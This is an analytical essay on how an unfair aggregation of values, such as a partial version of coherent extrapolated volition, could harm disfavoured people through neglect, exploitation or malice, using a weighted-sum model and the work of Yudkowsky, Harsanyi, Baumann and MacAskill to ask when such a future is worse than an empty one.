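# Neglect, exploitation and malice: three ways an unfair aggregation of values can harm people, and which could be worse than an empty future

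## Unfair aggregation and the three ways it can harm the people it disfavours

Aggregation, in ethics and in the theory of collective choice, means combining many people's preferences or values into one ranking of outcomes, which somebody then acts on. An election is a crude form of it. So is a cost-benefit study of a new road, in which the analyst adds up what the road is worth to each household, subtracts what it costs, and recommends building it if the result is above zero. In the simplest mathematical version, each person has a utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies her preferences. The rule multiplies each person's utility by her weight, adds up the results, and selects the outcome with the highest sum. If a person's weight is zero, what happens to her can affect the ranking only if other people have preferences about it.

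People aggregate their values because they share a world and want different things from it. The stakes are usually limited, and a bad decision about one road leaves room for a better decision about the next. But if somebody builds a machine intelligence powerful enough to carry out a single plan for the whole future, those given too little weight in that plan will have no later chance at a fairer decision. The people who do count might ignore them, use them for their own ends, or want them to suffer. These harms have different causes, and people disagree about which of them could make the result worse than an empty future.

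### Extrapolated volition and whom it counts

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal for arriving at such a plan. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but frustrate his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

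Extrapolated volition extends this idea from boxes to everything. It is what a person would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. The AI would work this out for each person and act where the answers agree. In a later wiki article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky supposes that nearly everyone would, on reflection, want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but that no agreement would emerge about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

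Agreement in this sense is more than a headcount. Yudkowsky lets a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity cancel a weak and muddled preference of 60%, and he wants blocking a plan to be easier than pushing one through. So a weighted sum is only a rough model of the proposal. It does capture the part that matters for fairness, namely whose wishes enter at all and how heavily. (Yudkowsky thinks the scheme far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, which leaves the reasoning about who should count as perhaps its most useful part.)

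The scheme counts every living human being equally. One reason is that the programmers are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky also imagines a man named Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Nobody else has a reason to recommend Dennis's principle. Each adviser would rather put in his own name, and when Yudkowsky removes all the names, he is left with a general policy of not listening to people like Dennis. He also considers terrorists who are building an AI and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would advise them to extrapolate the whole world and not only their own side, so he thinks he should do the same. Counting everyone also has a practical benefit, because people who all expect to count have less reason to fight over who controls the AI.

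Yudkowsky includes people with no power, such as small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, because they will live in the future that the plan shapes and ignoring them would be the act of a "jerk". He leaves out animals and the dead. He argues that if living people would come to care about animals on reflection, that care will already shape the outcome. Counting the animals' own extrapolated wishes might produce something horrible that the programmers could not easily undo. He adds that animals cannot withdraw political support from the project. This last reason looks weaker than the others, because infants cannot withdraw support either, and animals will also live in that future.

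Beings whose values are left out of the aggregation depend entirely on the goodwill of those whose values are included. Yudkowsky expects that goodwill to be enough to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting them in a world of superintelligent machines, and a small minority who strongly objected could block it. Whether giving a being zero weight leads to harm therefore depends on what the included people want.

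### How the weights become unfair

The simplest way to aggregate values unfairly is for whoever builds the system to leave people out. A builder could extrapolate only their own values, and a ruling party could extrapolate only those of its members. A milder version gives more weight to the wise and kind. Yudkowsky dislikes this because it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and because programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy.

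People who start with an equal say can also end up without one. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity turns out to care about being nice, however far the machine extrapolates. The other 80% might vote to strip the 20% of their say. Or they might let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The majority would lose nothing under such a rule, and its victims would have no vote because they do not exist yet. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility, but he declines to write a bill of rights into the machine because he thinks its author would then be deciding for humanity, and at most he would give a trusted person an off switch.

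In his later account, Yudkowsky supposes that 90% of people would happily live in a world where they owned artificial persons as slaves. He suggests letting the extrapolated volition of those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result for everyone. If it rejected the result, the machine would start again, leaving out whatever in people would care nothing for others' welfare if given unchecked power. This repair is itself an unequal weighting, but it has an unusual defence, because anyone who thinks it acceptable to shut others out has little standing to complain about being shut out.

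Bargaining power is a less obvious source of unfairness. Suppose that people negotiate instead of adding up utilities, and that if talks fail, a lottery picks one person to decide everything. This random-dictator baseline seems fair because everyone has the same chance of being picked. But suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For an ordinary person who expects Heaven from any other winner, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. She would do better to give the 1% every resource in the universe in exchange for a promise to hurt nobody. Yudkowsky credits the point to Thomas Cederborg and accepts it as sufficient reason not to bargain from this baseline.

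### The empty future as a point of comparison

The figures for Heaven and Hell are meaningful only because both are measured from the same zero, which is nothing at all. For whole plans, the zero is an empty future, one without sentient beings. We can then ask whether an unfair future is merely worse than a fair one or also worse than an empty one.

Whether an aggregation is fair is a separate matter from what it maximises. Imagine that three people, Ann, Ben and Cara, could follow one of two plans. If they share, each has a life worth 4. If Ann and Ben seize everything, they have 6 apiece and Cara has −15. Under an aggregation that gives Cara no weight, seizing scores 12 and sharing scores 8, so seizing is the right choice by that standard. Somebody who counts all three equally gets −3 for seizing and 12 for sharing, and concludes that an empty future, worth 0, would be better than seizing.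 If Cara had −5 instead, the total for seizing would be 7, so it would still be unfair and worse than sharing, but much better than an empty future.

So whether such a future is worse than an empty one depends on how badly the disfavoured fare and how many of them there are. How Cara fares depends on Ann and Ben's feelings about her as well as on her own weight of zero. Her effective weight (her own weight plus whatever concern or hostility the others add) can therefore be positive or negative. Treating an empty future as having zero value and adding up lives from there is also a choice, and rival views in population ethics value it differently.

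### Neglect, exploitation and malice

In neglect, the disfavoured get no weight, and the favoured neither use them nor care how they fare. For example, a tribe that the planners forgot might still be dying of malaria after everyone else has a cure.

In exploitation, the favoured use the disfavoured for some other end, and any suffering is a by-product. Tobias Baumann, who studies how the future could contain vast suffering, describes a possible case in *A typology of s-risks* (2018). He notes that evolution uses pain, which suggests that artificial minds might learn more efficiently with negative reward signals, and that sufficiently complex learners of this kind might really suffer. An economy could run on such minds even if none of their owners wished them harm.

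Malice is when others want the disfavoured to suffer, either for its own sake or because they think the suffering is deserved. A regime that torments heretics forever because its members believe justice requires it is malicious in this sense, even if nobody enjoys it. Its members have a hostile preference, meaning one that is satisfied more the worse another person does.

Neglect, exploitation and malice differ in whether the favoured would lose anything if the disfavoured vanished, and in whether they would lose anything if the disfavoured did the same work without suffering. To lose here means to be worse off, by the favoured people's own preferences, than they actually are.

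If the forgotten tribe vanished, the planners would not notice. If the artificial workers vanished, production would stop and their owners would certainly lose, but the owners would lose nothing if the same minds learned just as fast without pain. The persecutors would lose if a heretic vanished or if he stayed in his cell and felt fine, because in both cases they would think he had escaped justice.

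The question about painless work has to assume that the painless version requires no sacrifice. Baumann points out that people who cause suffering as a by-product may prefer an alternative without it, yet refuse to make any sacrifice for one. Their unwillingness can do enormous damage, but it is not a wish for anybody to suffer. Real arrangements will often mix motives, with owners who want the work and overseers who enjoy whipping the workers, so it makes more sense to apply the questions to each preference than to a society as a whole.

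This distinction resembles an older one in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the view that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. It also reports a revision by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who contrasts harming people by deliberately involving them in one's purpose with harming them in other ways. On Quinn's account, the harm itself need not be useful to the person who involves them. That fits exploitation well, because the owner needs the worker but has no use for the worker's pain. We can sort the harms without deciding whether using people makes their suffering morally worse.

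### Two hard cases

Domination means holding others in subjection because one values their submission itself. Adam Smith thought the motive common. In a passage from *The Wealth of Nations*, reproduced in *The Other Adam Smith, Part 3*, he writes that pride makes man "love to domineer" and that having to persuade his inferiors mortifies him. Smith concludes that a man will generally prefer slaves to free workers where the law and the work allow it, although Smith considered slave labour inefficient. He is generalising about human pride without measurements, but the motive he describes is coherent and poses some difficulty for the test.

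A master of this kind would clearly lose if his slaves vanished. Whether he would lose if they stopped suffering depends on what he values in their submission. If he wants obedience and deference, contented slaves would satisfy him, and he resembles an exploiter. If he enjoys overriding a will that resists him, then some of their distress is part of what he wants, and he is close to malice. A mere exploiter would have no reason to refuse free workers who did the same job at the same cost, but Smith's master would. This is why domination lies between exploitation and malice.

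The other hard case is killing people for the resources they occupy. This sounds much worse than neglect, yet the killers would lose nothing if their victims vanished, and would be saved the effort of killing them. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) built a theory of class around whether oppressors need the people they oppress. He defines exploitation by three elements: the exploiters' welfare depends on the deprivation of the exploited, this works by excluding the exploited from productive resources, and the exploiters appropriate their labour. When only the third element is missing, he calls it "nonexploitative economic oppression", in which the privileged group does not need the other group.

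His example is the treatment of indigenous peoples by European settlers. In both North America and South Africa the settlers prospered by excluding people from the land. In South Africa they also relied on indigenous labour, on farms and later in mines. In North America they did not, and Wright argues that this made a strategy of genocide possible there. Exploitation restrains the exploiter, who needs his workers alive. (Wright also uses "domination" more broadly than Smith's case suggests, for any relation in which one person directs and controls another's activities.)

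Under the vanishing question, killing for land therefore counts as a violent form of neglect, although the killing is deliberate and "neglect" is an uncomfortably mild word for it. Hatred that wants a group gone, and would be just as content if the group had never existed, also counts as neglect. This classification is defensible for the comparison with an empty future. A victim killed for her land loses the rest of her life, possibly after great suffering, but the killers have no reason to prolong that suffering. An exploiter has a reason to keep his workers alive and working for as long as they are useful, and a persecutor may have a reason to continue indefinitely.

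### Baumann's natural, incidental and agential risks

Baumann classifies s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, by how the suffering comes about, whereas neglect, exploitation and malice differ in what the favoured want from the disfavoured. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent; the suffering of wild animals would be one if it were common on many planets. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal produces suffering that nobody is trying to cause. Agential s-risks arise when somebody intends harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or a desire for vengeance.

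The two schemes agree most closely on malice. Sadists, haters and avengers are agential in Baumann's terms, and all of them would lose something if their victims stopped suffering. Baumann also classes threats as agential risks, as when one side in a war threatens a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield. That case fits malice poorly, because the threatener wants a concession and would lose nothing by sparing the victims if a convincing fake could get it. He uses their suffering as a means to an end, which makes him an exploiter, and a particularly dangerous one.

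Baumann's incidental category includes both neglect and exploitation, and he says the agents responsible may be indifferent to the suffering they cause. Factory farming belongs there as exploitation, because its customers need the animals. The category also includes the spread of wild animal suffering by people who terraform other planets. This is neglect if the settlers wanted only the forests and never thought about what lived in them. Baumann lists entertainment as incidental too, mentioning gladiator fights and public executions, but it is harder to place. A future audience that would be equally happy with characters who feel nothing is exploiting the ones who do feel, but the same show is malicious if the audience insists on real pain.

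Natural suffering counts as neglect when somebody could relieve it and does not bother; otherwise it involves none of the three harms. Baumann's categories also apply only to suffering above a certain scale. He does not count today's animal farming as an s-risk that has already happened, because the suffering would have to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. The three harms have no such threshold, and any of them can be done to a single person like Cara.

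## A worked model of the three harms

What happens to Cara depends on the weight she is given, what Ann and Ben can gain from her, and how they feel about her. A small model separates these influences and shows how strong each must be before the total falls below that of an empty future.

### The effective-weight formula

Let h(k) stand for person k's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, with zero as the level that is neither better nor worse than not existing. Her utility is a different number, because people also have preferences about lives other than their own. In the model, person j's utility is his own welfare plus some fraction of everybody else's:

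u(j) = h(j) + Σ a(j,k) × h(k), summed over every other person k

The coefficient a(j,k) is positive if j wishes k well, zero if he is indifferent to her and negative if he is hostile. A coefficient of −0.02 means that j would give up one unit of his own welfare to take more than fifty from k. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* uses a single such coefficient, and suggests that its results may also hold for more complicated preferences that are roughly linear when altruism or spite is weak. This is useful here because very small coefficients matter a great deal.

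Write w(j) for person j's weight in the aggregation. Cara's welfare enters the weighted sum through her own utility, and enters it again through the utility of everyone who has feelings about her. Collecting all the terms that contain her welfare gives her effective weight:

effective weight of k = w(k) + Σ w(j) × a(j,k), summed over every other person j

A rule that picks the highest sum in effect gives each person's welfare a weight proportional to this number, whatever the official weights are.

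The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a two-person example. Person 1 cares only about himself. Person 2 cares about herself and half as much about person 1, so total utility counts his welfare 1.5 times and hers once. In state x their welfare levels are 2 and 7, and in state y they are 6 and 2. Total welfare is higher in x, by 9 to 8, but total utility is higher in y, by 11 to 10. Ng thinks society should choose x, because total welfare already counts person 1 in full and adding person 2's concern for him counts him again. He would leave out pure malice as well as pure altruism.

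As in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, the model uses the weighted sum of utilities to select the outcome and the unweighted sum of welfare to evaluate it.

Ng also distinguishes concern for others that affects your own welfare from concern that does not. A mother's grief for her child lowers her welfare, and he thinks it should count. To illustrate the second kind of concern, he imagines a devil who offers you two buttons. One gives you a slightly happier life and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives everyone else a good life. Whichever you press, you will remember nothing afterwards. He says most people would press the second, although their own welfare would be lower.

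Hostility divides in the same way. If a sadist enjoys his victim's pain, the enjoyment is part of his welfare and counts in the total. A believer who wants heretics punished, but feels no better when they are, has only a preference. The coefficients below represent preferences like the believer's, which affect the choice but add nothing to total welfare.

### Ninety favoured people and ten disfavoured

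Suppose 90 favoured people each have a weight of 1 and a life worth +10, and are indifferent to one another. Another 10 people have a weight of zero.

In neglect, every coefficient towards the ten is zero, so their effective weight is also zero. Total welfare is 900 if the ten are absent and 890 if they live slightly bad lives at −1 each. The rule would allocate nothing to raising them from −1 to +10, which may be a serious injustice. But the total would fall to zero only if the ten sank to −90 each, or if there were 900 people at −1 instead of ten.

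Exploitation also leaves the effective weight at zero, but the favoured people's own welfare now depends on using the ten. Suppose each favoured person gains 1 from the victims' work and each victim falls to −20. The favoured have 990 between them and the victims have −200, so the total is 790. This is worse than neglect but still far better than an empty future.

More victims would change that. If the favoured still have 990 between them, the total is +10 with 49 victims and −10 with 50. But this assumes the benefit stays fixed as the number of victims grows, and owners who gained nothing from extra workers would have no reason to acquire them. If the benefit grows in step instead, each extra victim adds 9 to the favoured group's total and loses 20, so the overall total drops by 11 per victim and turns negative at the 82nd. The second version is more worrying despite its higher threshold,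 because the owners want to keep adding victims. In a fixed population of 100, exploitation on these terms can't make the total negative. Where somebody can manufacture the victims, as with Baumann's artificial learners, the rule allows their number to pass 82.

A little goodwill towards the victims would prevent exploitation. Compared with a world without the ten victims, exploitation leaves the favoured 90 units better off and the victims 200 units worse off, so the rule excludes it once the victims' effective weight exceeds 0.45. Ninety people with a coefficient of just over 0.005 each would supply that much, even if the victims had no weight of their own. Yudkowsky's hope that human sympathy will protect animals therefore looks reasonable, provided that the sympathy is not lost in the aggregation or cancelled by hostility.

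Now let each of the 90 have a coefficient of −0.02 towards each of the ten. None of them would pay much to hurt anybody. But 90 × −0.02 is −1.8, and that is each victim's effective weight. The rule now counts every unit of suffering as a gain of 1.8. An exploiter has no reason to push his workers below whatever level the work requires, whereas here each further drop improves the score. Once the ten are below −90 each, the total is negative, without anyone having to create a single new victim. (Smith's domineering master needs both parts of the model, a gain from using his slaves and perhaps a small negative coefficient for the distress he likes to cause.)

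Giving the ten full weight raises their effective weight only from −1.8 to −0.8, so an aggregation that counts all 100 people equally would still rank an outcome in which they suffer above one in which they don't, if nothing else had to be given up. Full weight is enough to protect a victim from a lone enemy. If one person has a coefficient of −0.5 and the rest are indifferent, the victim's effective weight is +0.5 with full weight and −0.5 with zero weight.

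So zero weight does no harm by itself, but it removes a defence against other people's hostility. How well a positive weight protects someone depends on how many enemies they have. With 90 enemies, an average coefficient of about −0.011 cancels a full weight of 1. With a billion, an average of minus one billionth is enough. It is strange to give a faint dislike so much power, and this is Ng's complaint about counting the same welfare over and over.

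His remedy would be to remove the coefficients before adding up. Each person's effective weight would then equal her own weight. This would protect both people who count fully and people who count for nothing from pure malice, but those who count for nothing would also lose the protection of other people's goodwill, which is the only protection animals have under Yudkowsky's scheme. Removing only the hostile coefficients would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which preferences deserve to count.

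Summing also ignores how concern is distributed. If 80 people have a coefficient of −0.02 and the other ten have +0.2, the ten supply +2 against −1.6, and a small group of protectors wins. A small group of intense haters could equally outweigh a mildly benevolent majority. (Bargaining from a random-dictator baseline can give such a group more power still.)

### When harm is cheaper than happiness

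So far the model has assumed that harming people uses no resources. In practice, the resources used to make one person suffer could have made another happy, so it matters a great deal how much suffering or happiness the same resources can produce.

Yudkowsky uses the term negative skew for the assumption that a given resource can produce far more suffering than happiness. In his illustration, the same resource yields at most +1 in friendly hands and −100 in hostile ones. If the model uses these figures and returns are linear, the thousandth unit of resource has as much effect as the first. A unit used to help a favoured person adds 1 to the score, and a unit used to hurt someone adds 100 times the size of that person's negative effective weight. Once that weight is below −0.01, hurting that person adds more to the score than helping the favoured one. Because returns are linear, this stays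 true however many units are used, so maximising the score means using every unit for harm.

Without skew, the rule would do this only below −1. Giving the ten victims full weight would then protect them from any harm that used up resources, because it would raise their figure from −1.8 to −0.8. With a skew of 100 to 1, the threshold is higher, and both figures are far below it.

Even mild hostility can lead to this outcome. With a coefficient of −0.005, a favoured person who spent a unit of his own on harm would get 0.5 in satisfied hostility and lose 1 in happiness, so he would keep the unit. But the same suffering satisfies all 90 favoured people at once, which makes it what economists call a public good. Together they get 45 from it, and the aggregation devotes the whole future to harm, though none of them would have spent his own unit on it.

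With zero weight for the victim, 90 people need an average coefficient of only about −0.00011 to push her below −0.01. If she has full weight, they need about −0.0112, roughly a hundred times as much. A person's own vote therefore protects them more when harming them takes few resources, but the protection is still limited. How many people would still be even this hostile after reflection is an empirical question.

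Negative skew is a contested assumption. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, expects by default that ideal hardware would produce as much pleasure as pain per unit of energy. Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has said what a unit of either would be, and compares the question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. He adds that hardware for pain could be cheaper to build even if it were no cheaper to run. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, doubts that the best pleasure can be as intense as the worst suffering, and mentions an Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. Knutsson's objection is the most fundamental, because without common units neither 100 to 1 nor 1 to 1 has a clear meaning. The ratio of 100 is best read as an illustration of what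 a large skew would do.

Linear returns are also an assumption. Suppose the victims have an effective weight of −0.001 and 10,000 units of resource are available. The table compares linear returns with diminishing, square-root returns, where four times the spending gives only twice the result.

| Returns | Spent on harm | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Both diminishing | 99 | about 100 | about 995 |
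| Only happiness diminishing | 9,975 | 5 | 997,500 |
| Only harm diminishing | less than 1 | about 10,000 | 5 |

If returns to both happiness and harm are linear, hostility this weak has no effect. If both have diminishing returns, the rule no longer puts everything into one or the other, and spends 1% on harm and 99% on happiness. The result still contains ten times as much suffering as happiness, because the first units of harm are so effective. If only happiness has diminishing returns, the favoured soon have nearly everything they can use, and almost all the rest goes to harm. If only harm has diminishing returns, the damage stays trivial. Even at an effective weight of −1.8, the rule would spend 8,100 units on harm and anything beyond that on happiness, so a rich enough future would still be good on balance.

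Which row is closest to the truth depends largely on whether new minds can be created. A single person can probably become only so happy or so miserable, which suggests diminishing returns to the resources used on them. Creating more people makes returns close to linear again, for both happiness and suffering. Much then depends on what hostile people want. Someone who hates ten particular enemies has no use for an eleventh, while someone who simply wants there to be suffering can always use more resources to create it.

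### Harsanyi's theorem and the sign of the weights

The standard reason for using a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability), and that the social ranking works the same way. It also assumes Pareto Indifference, the condition that if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society. These assumptions imply that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

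Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with two people and some fruit to explain why the values must add up. One coin toss gives both people a fruit they like or gives both a coconut, which neither wants. A second toss decides which of them gets the good fruit and which gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances under either toss, so the two tosses must be equally good. So the value of both getting good fruit, measured from the outcome with two coconuts, has to equal the value of one getting it plus the value of the other getting it.

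The theorem leaves open whether the weights are positive, because Pareto Indifference allows a person's welfare to count for nothing or even to count against the total (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). A rule that gives Cara a weight of zero or −1 satisfies this condition. Excluding such rules requires a stronger condition, Strong Pareto, under which an option is better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Making the weights equal requires a further condition, Anonymity, under which swapping people's utilities makes no difference.

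*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a friendly AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other rule might choose something that is worse for everyone. The argument requires only that the AI prefer A to B whenever everybody does. A rule that maximises Ann's utility and ignores everyone else meets this condition, because whenever everybody prefers A to B, Ann does too. So the argument supports using a weighted sum, but it doesn't protect people whom the weights disfavour.

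Even together, Strong Pareto and Anonymity do not rule out malice if they apply to preferences. In the example with 90 hostile people and an official weight of 1 for everyone, each victim's effective weight is still −0.8. Hurting a victim pleases 90 people and displeases at least one, so the Pareto condition does not forbid it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, state the condition in terms of what is good for each person, not what each person prefers. On that reading, the weights apply directly to welfare and must be positive, and a rule that made somebody worse off while nobody's life went better would violate the condition. Whether pure hostility can enter the aggregation therefore depends on the reading of "better for everyone".

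Any sum also needs a common scale. Preferences alone don't provide one, because doubling all of Cara's utility numbers leaves her preferences unchanged but has the same effect on the sum as doubling her weight. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what goes wrong if one adds up everyone's utility functions. One answer was that somebody first has to choose a scaling, and that the usual ways of choosing one can give different results when an option drops out.

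A natural-looking fix is to scale each person's values so that the distance between their best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. Each unit of loss then counts a hundredth as much for somebody who could lose 1,000 units as for somebody who could lose 10. If suffering can go much deeper than happiness can rise, this rule would give the people with the most to lose the least weight per unit of loss, even though it appears to treat everyone alike.

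Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that the theorem sums utilities, which need not increase linearly with welfare. If each extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the last, the sum gives priority to the worst off. The judgements in the 90-and-10 example would then change. For instance, someone who counted every unit of welfare below zero double would put the threshold for exploitation at 25 victims instead of 50, with the favoured people's gain held fixed.

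Finally, the theorem as applied to CEV assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, so the model's calculations about manufactured victims go beyond what Harsanyi's argument supports. If the rule can add people, those who run it have an incentive to create people whose preferences make the sum more favorable.

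## The view that an unfair future is still far better than none

In the worked model, 90 people with good lives and ten neglected people with slightly bad ones came to a total of 890, against 0 for an empty future. People who think that an unfair future would still be far better than none expect a real one to look roughly like that. They don't have to play down the unfairness. According to *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, it would be a "tragedy of enormous proportions" if a single modern society locked in its current values, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs 2,000 years ago. But that tragedy consists in losing later moral progress, and a world can fall far short of what it might have been while still being well worth having. (Rome also had slaves and gladiators, so it is an awkward example for anyone who hopes the disfavoured will merely be forgotten.)

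### Comparing the two futures person by person

Suppose Ann and Ben control the plan and give Cara no thought. They each get a life worth 6, while Cara dies painlessly in her sleep just before the plan begins. In an empty future, all three would get nothing, so the unfair plan makes Ann and Ben better off and Cara no worse off. Cara can complain that they didn't share, because sharing would have given her a life worth 4, but not that they failed to bring about an empty future, since she would have got nothing from that either.

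This argument is attractive because it doesn't require weighing Ann's welfare against Cara's, so it needs no common scale. Negative skew doesn't affect it, because the plan contains no suffering. It requires only Strong Pareto, applied to people's welfare rather than their preferences.

In *On the prospects of longtermism*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2024) distinguish what is bad in itself, such as pain, from what is bad only by comparison, such as the absence of a pleasure. Cara's painless death is bad only by comparison. An empty future involves the same loss for Ann and Ben as well as Cara.

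The argument assumes that neglect brings no suffering, though a weaker premise would be enough: that no neglected person's remaining life is worse than nothing overall. A person whom the planners ignore but who has another 30 decent years does better than she would if the future were empty from tomorrow. But someone who spends her last years dying slowly of a curable disease may do worse, and the argument fails if even one person does.

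There is good reason to expect such people. Persson and Savulescu point out that a good life takes constant effort and resources, and that people who do nothing soon suffer from thirst, hunger and cold. If the favoured take all the resources and forget about everybody else, they leave the others in roughly this state, because somebody would have to arrange a painless death.

If the ten neglected people are at −1 each, a defender of the view has to rely again on adding up everyone's welfare. The total is still excellent, but those ten people are worse off than they would be in an empty future. Anyone who refuses to offset one person's misery with another's happiness can reject this reasoning and still accept the argument about Cara.

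### How a small minority could prevent cruelty

People whose values get no weight may still have friends whose values do. This is why Yudkowsky thinks that a vegan needn't seize control of the machine to protect animals. He expects that a small minority could block cruelty, an idea that draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, a proposal for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence, much of which can be used on a single decision that matters greatly under that theory. People who strongly oppose hurting animals could likewise use much of their influence to prevent it, and hardly anyone would have much reason to use influence against them.

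In the weighted-sum model, suppose 95 people would each gain 0.01 from a practice that hurts animals, and five vegans would each lose 1. The total is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so the rule rejects the practice. Even a single vegan among 100 people would be enough to block it, because a loss of 1 outweighs the others' total gain of 0.99. But if the other 95 people gained 0.1 each, their total gain of 9.5 would outweigh the five vegans' loss of 5, and the rule would allow the practice. Yudkowsky accepts that a minority would also be outweighed if most people gained enough from owning slaves.

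In a simple vote, the vegans would lose by 95 to 5. Even if strength of feeling counts, a vegan who uses her influence to protect animals has less left for anything else she wants. Yudkowsky thinks this is fair, because the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her rather than to somebody who doesn't care about animals.

An unfair aggregation may also leave out the people who would protect others. Suppose 1% of humanity would object strongly enough to matter. A random group of a thousand people would almost certainly include at least one of them, but a group of a hundred would have about a 63% chance, and a group of ten only about 10%. These figures are probably too high, because people who seize control of the future are not a random sample, and a group that excludes others because it despises them will include few people who care about them.

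A rule that gives more influence to intensely kind people also gives more to intensely cruel people, so the argument also depends on the claim that people who want to do good for its own sake greatly outnumber those who want to do harm.

### Doing good, and doing harm, for its own sake

The philosopher William MacAskill makes that claim in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). As Persson and Savulescu report it, he argues that people sometimes produce good things simply because they are good, but rarely produce bad things simply because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities were typically a means to some other goal or a side effect of pursuing it, and sadists may partly want power and status. He concludes that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst, which gives some reason to expect the future to be better than nothing. He admits that the worst possible world would be worse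 than the best one would be good.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* relies on a similar idea. If we extrapolate from how humans, farmed animals and wild animals live now, it is unclear whether spreading sentient beings to other planets would be good. Its case for optimism is that future agents will probably care morally about much the same things as people do today.

Persson and Savulescu accept MacAskill's claim about motives but not his conclusion, because harm is much easier to cause than benefit. Anybody with a car could kill or injure a crowd of people, but hardly anybody could save as many. Humanity has built weapons that could kill billions and has no device that could do a comparable amount of good. People who only want advantages for themselves and their families can therefore do enormous damage as a side effect or by mistake. Persson and Savulescu also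 find a gap in the reasoning about likelihood, because even if the best future is more likely than the worst, some moderately bad future could be more likely than either.

Their reply is persuasive as a warning against expecting a good future. It is less persuasive as a reason to prefer an empty one, because the easiest ways of doing harm tend to kill people. A nuclear war could cause terrible suffering and destroy everything that might have followed, but the dead don't go on suffering. To make a future much worse than an empty one, the suffering has to last. That requires somebody to keep the victims alive, or a population that keeps itself going, as wild animals do. (Persson and Savulescu do think that if catastrophes of the kind they describe lay ahead, painless extinction beforehand would be better.)

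MacAskill's claim is also narrower than it seems. People who torment heretics in the name of justice are not pursuing evil for its own sake, but their preference is still hostile. Malice could therefore be common even if nobody ever pursued evil for its own sake.

### When kindness costs almost nothing

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a further reason for optimism in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the future go well. People usually have both selfish and altruistic preferences, and the selfish ones are easier to fully satisfy. A tenth house adds hardly anything to its owner's life, but the thousandth person the owner helps benefits as much as the first. If people become millions or billions of times richer, even those with only a weak wish to do good could spend most of their money on it.

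In the exploitation example, the victims needed an effective weight of more than 0.45 to be safe. If wealth reduces each favoured person's gain from using them from 1 to 0.1, a weight of just over 0.045 is enough. The 90 could supply that with very little goodwill, an average coefficient of about 0.0005.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about the argument because some selfish wants may never be satisfied. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies the way others collect stamps, or want more monuments than a rival has. They also roughly estimate that billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away around $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income.

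This evidence is more discouraging if we ask, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, whether the future will be nearly as good as it could be. A small share may be plenty to make the future better than an empty one. Someone a billion times richer than today who gave away a thousandth of her income would give a million times what she now earns. If the number of people in need stayed the same, that could easily pay for their food and medicine.

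But she has to be willing to give the thousandth. If her selfish wants never diminish, she may give nothing however rich she becomes, because the next dollar always does more for her when she spends it on herself. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how such people might still end up funding something good. It imagines ten billion people with $100 trillion between them, each with the following utility:

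u = √(basics) + 0.025 × (personal projects) + 0.000000000005 × (shared good)

Basics are things like food and shelter. Personal projects might be simulations of oneself, which nobody else values. Everyone slightly values the shared good, such as new civilisations of happy people, and each person cares about the total amount spent on it, no matter who pays.

| Who decides | Basics | Personal projects | Shared good |
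|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost everything | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

After spending $400 on basics, a person deciding alone switches to personal projects, because each dollar spent on them adds 0.025, more than another dollar of basics would. A dollar she alone spends on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if everyone agrees to match her, each dollar she gives puts ten billion dollars into the shared good, which she values at 0.05. Everyone then does better by funding the shared good instead of personal projects.

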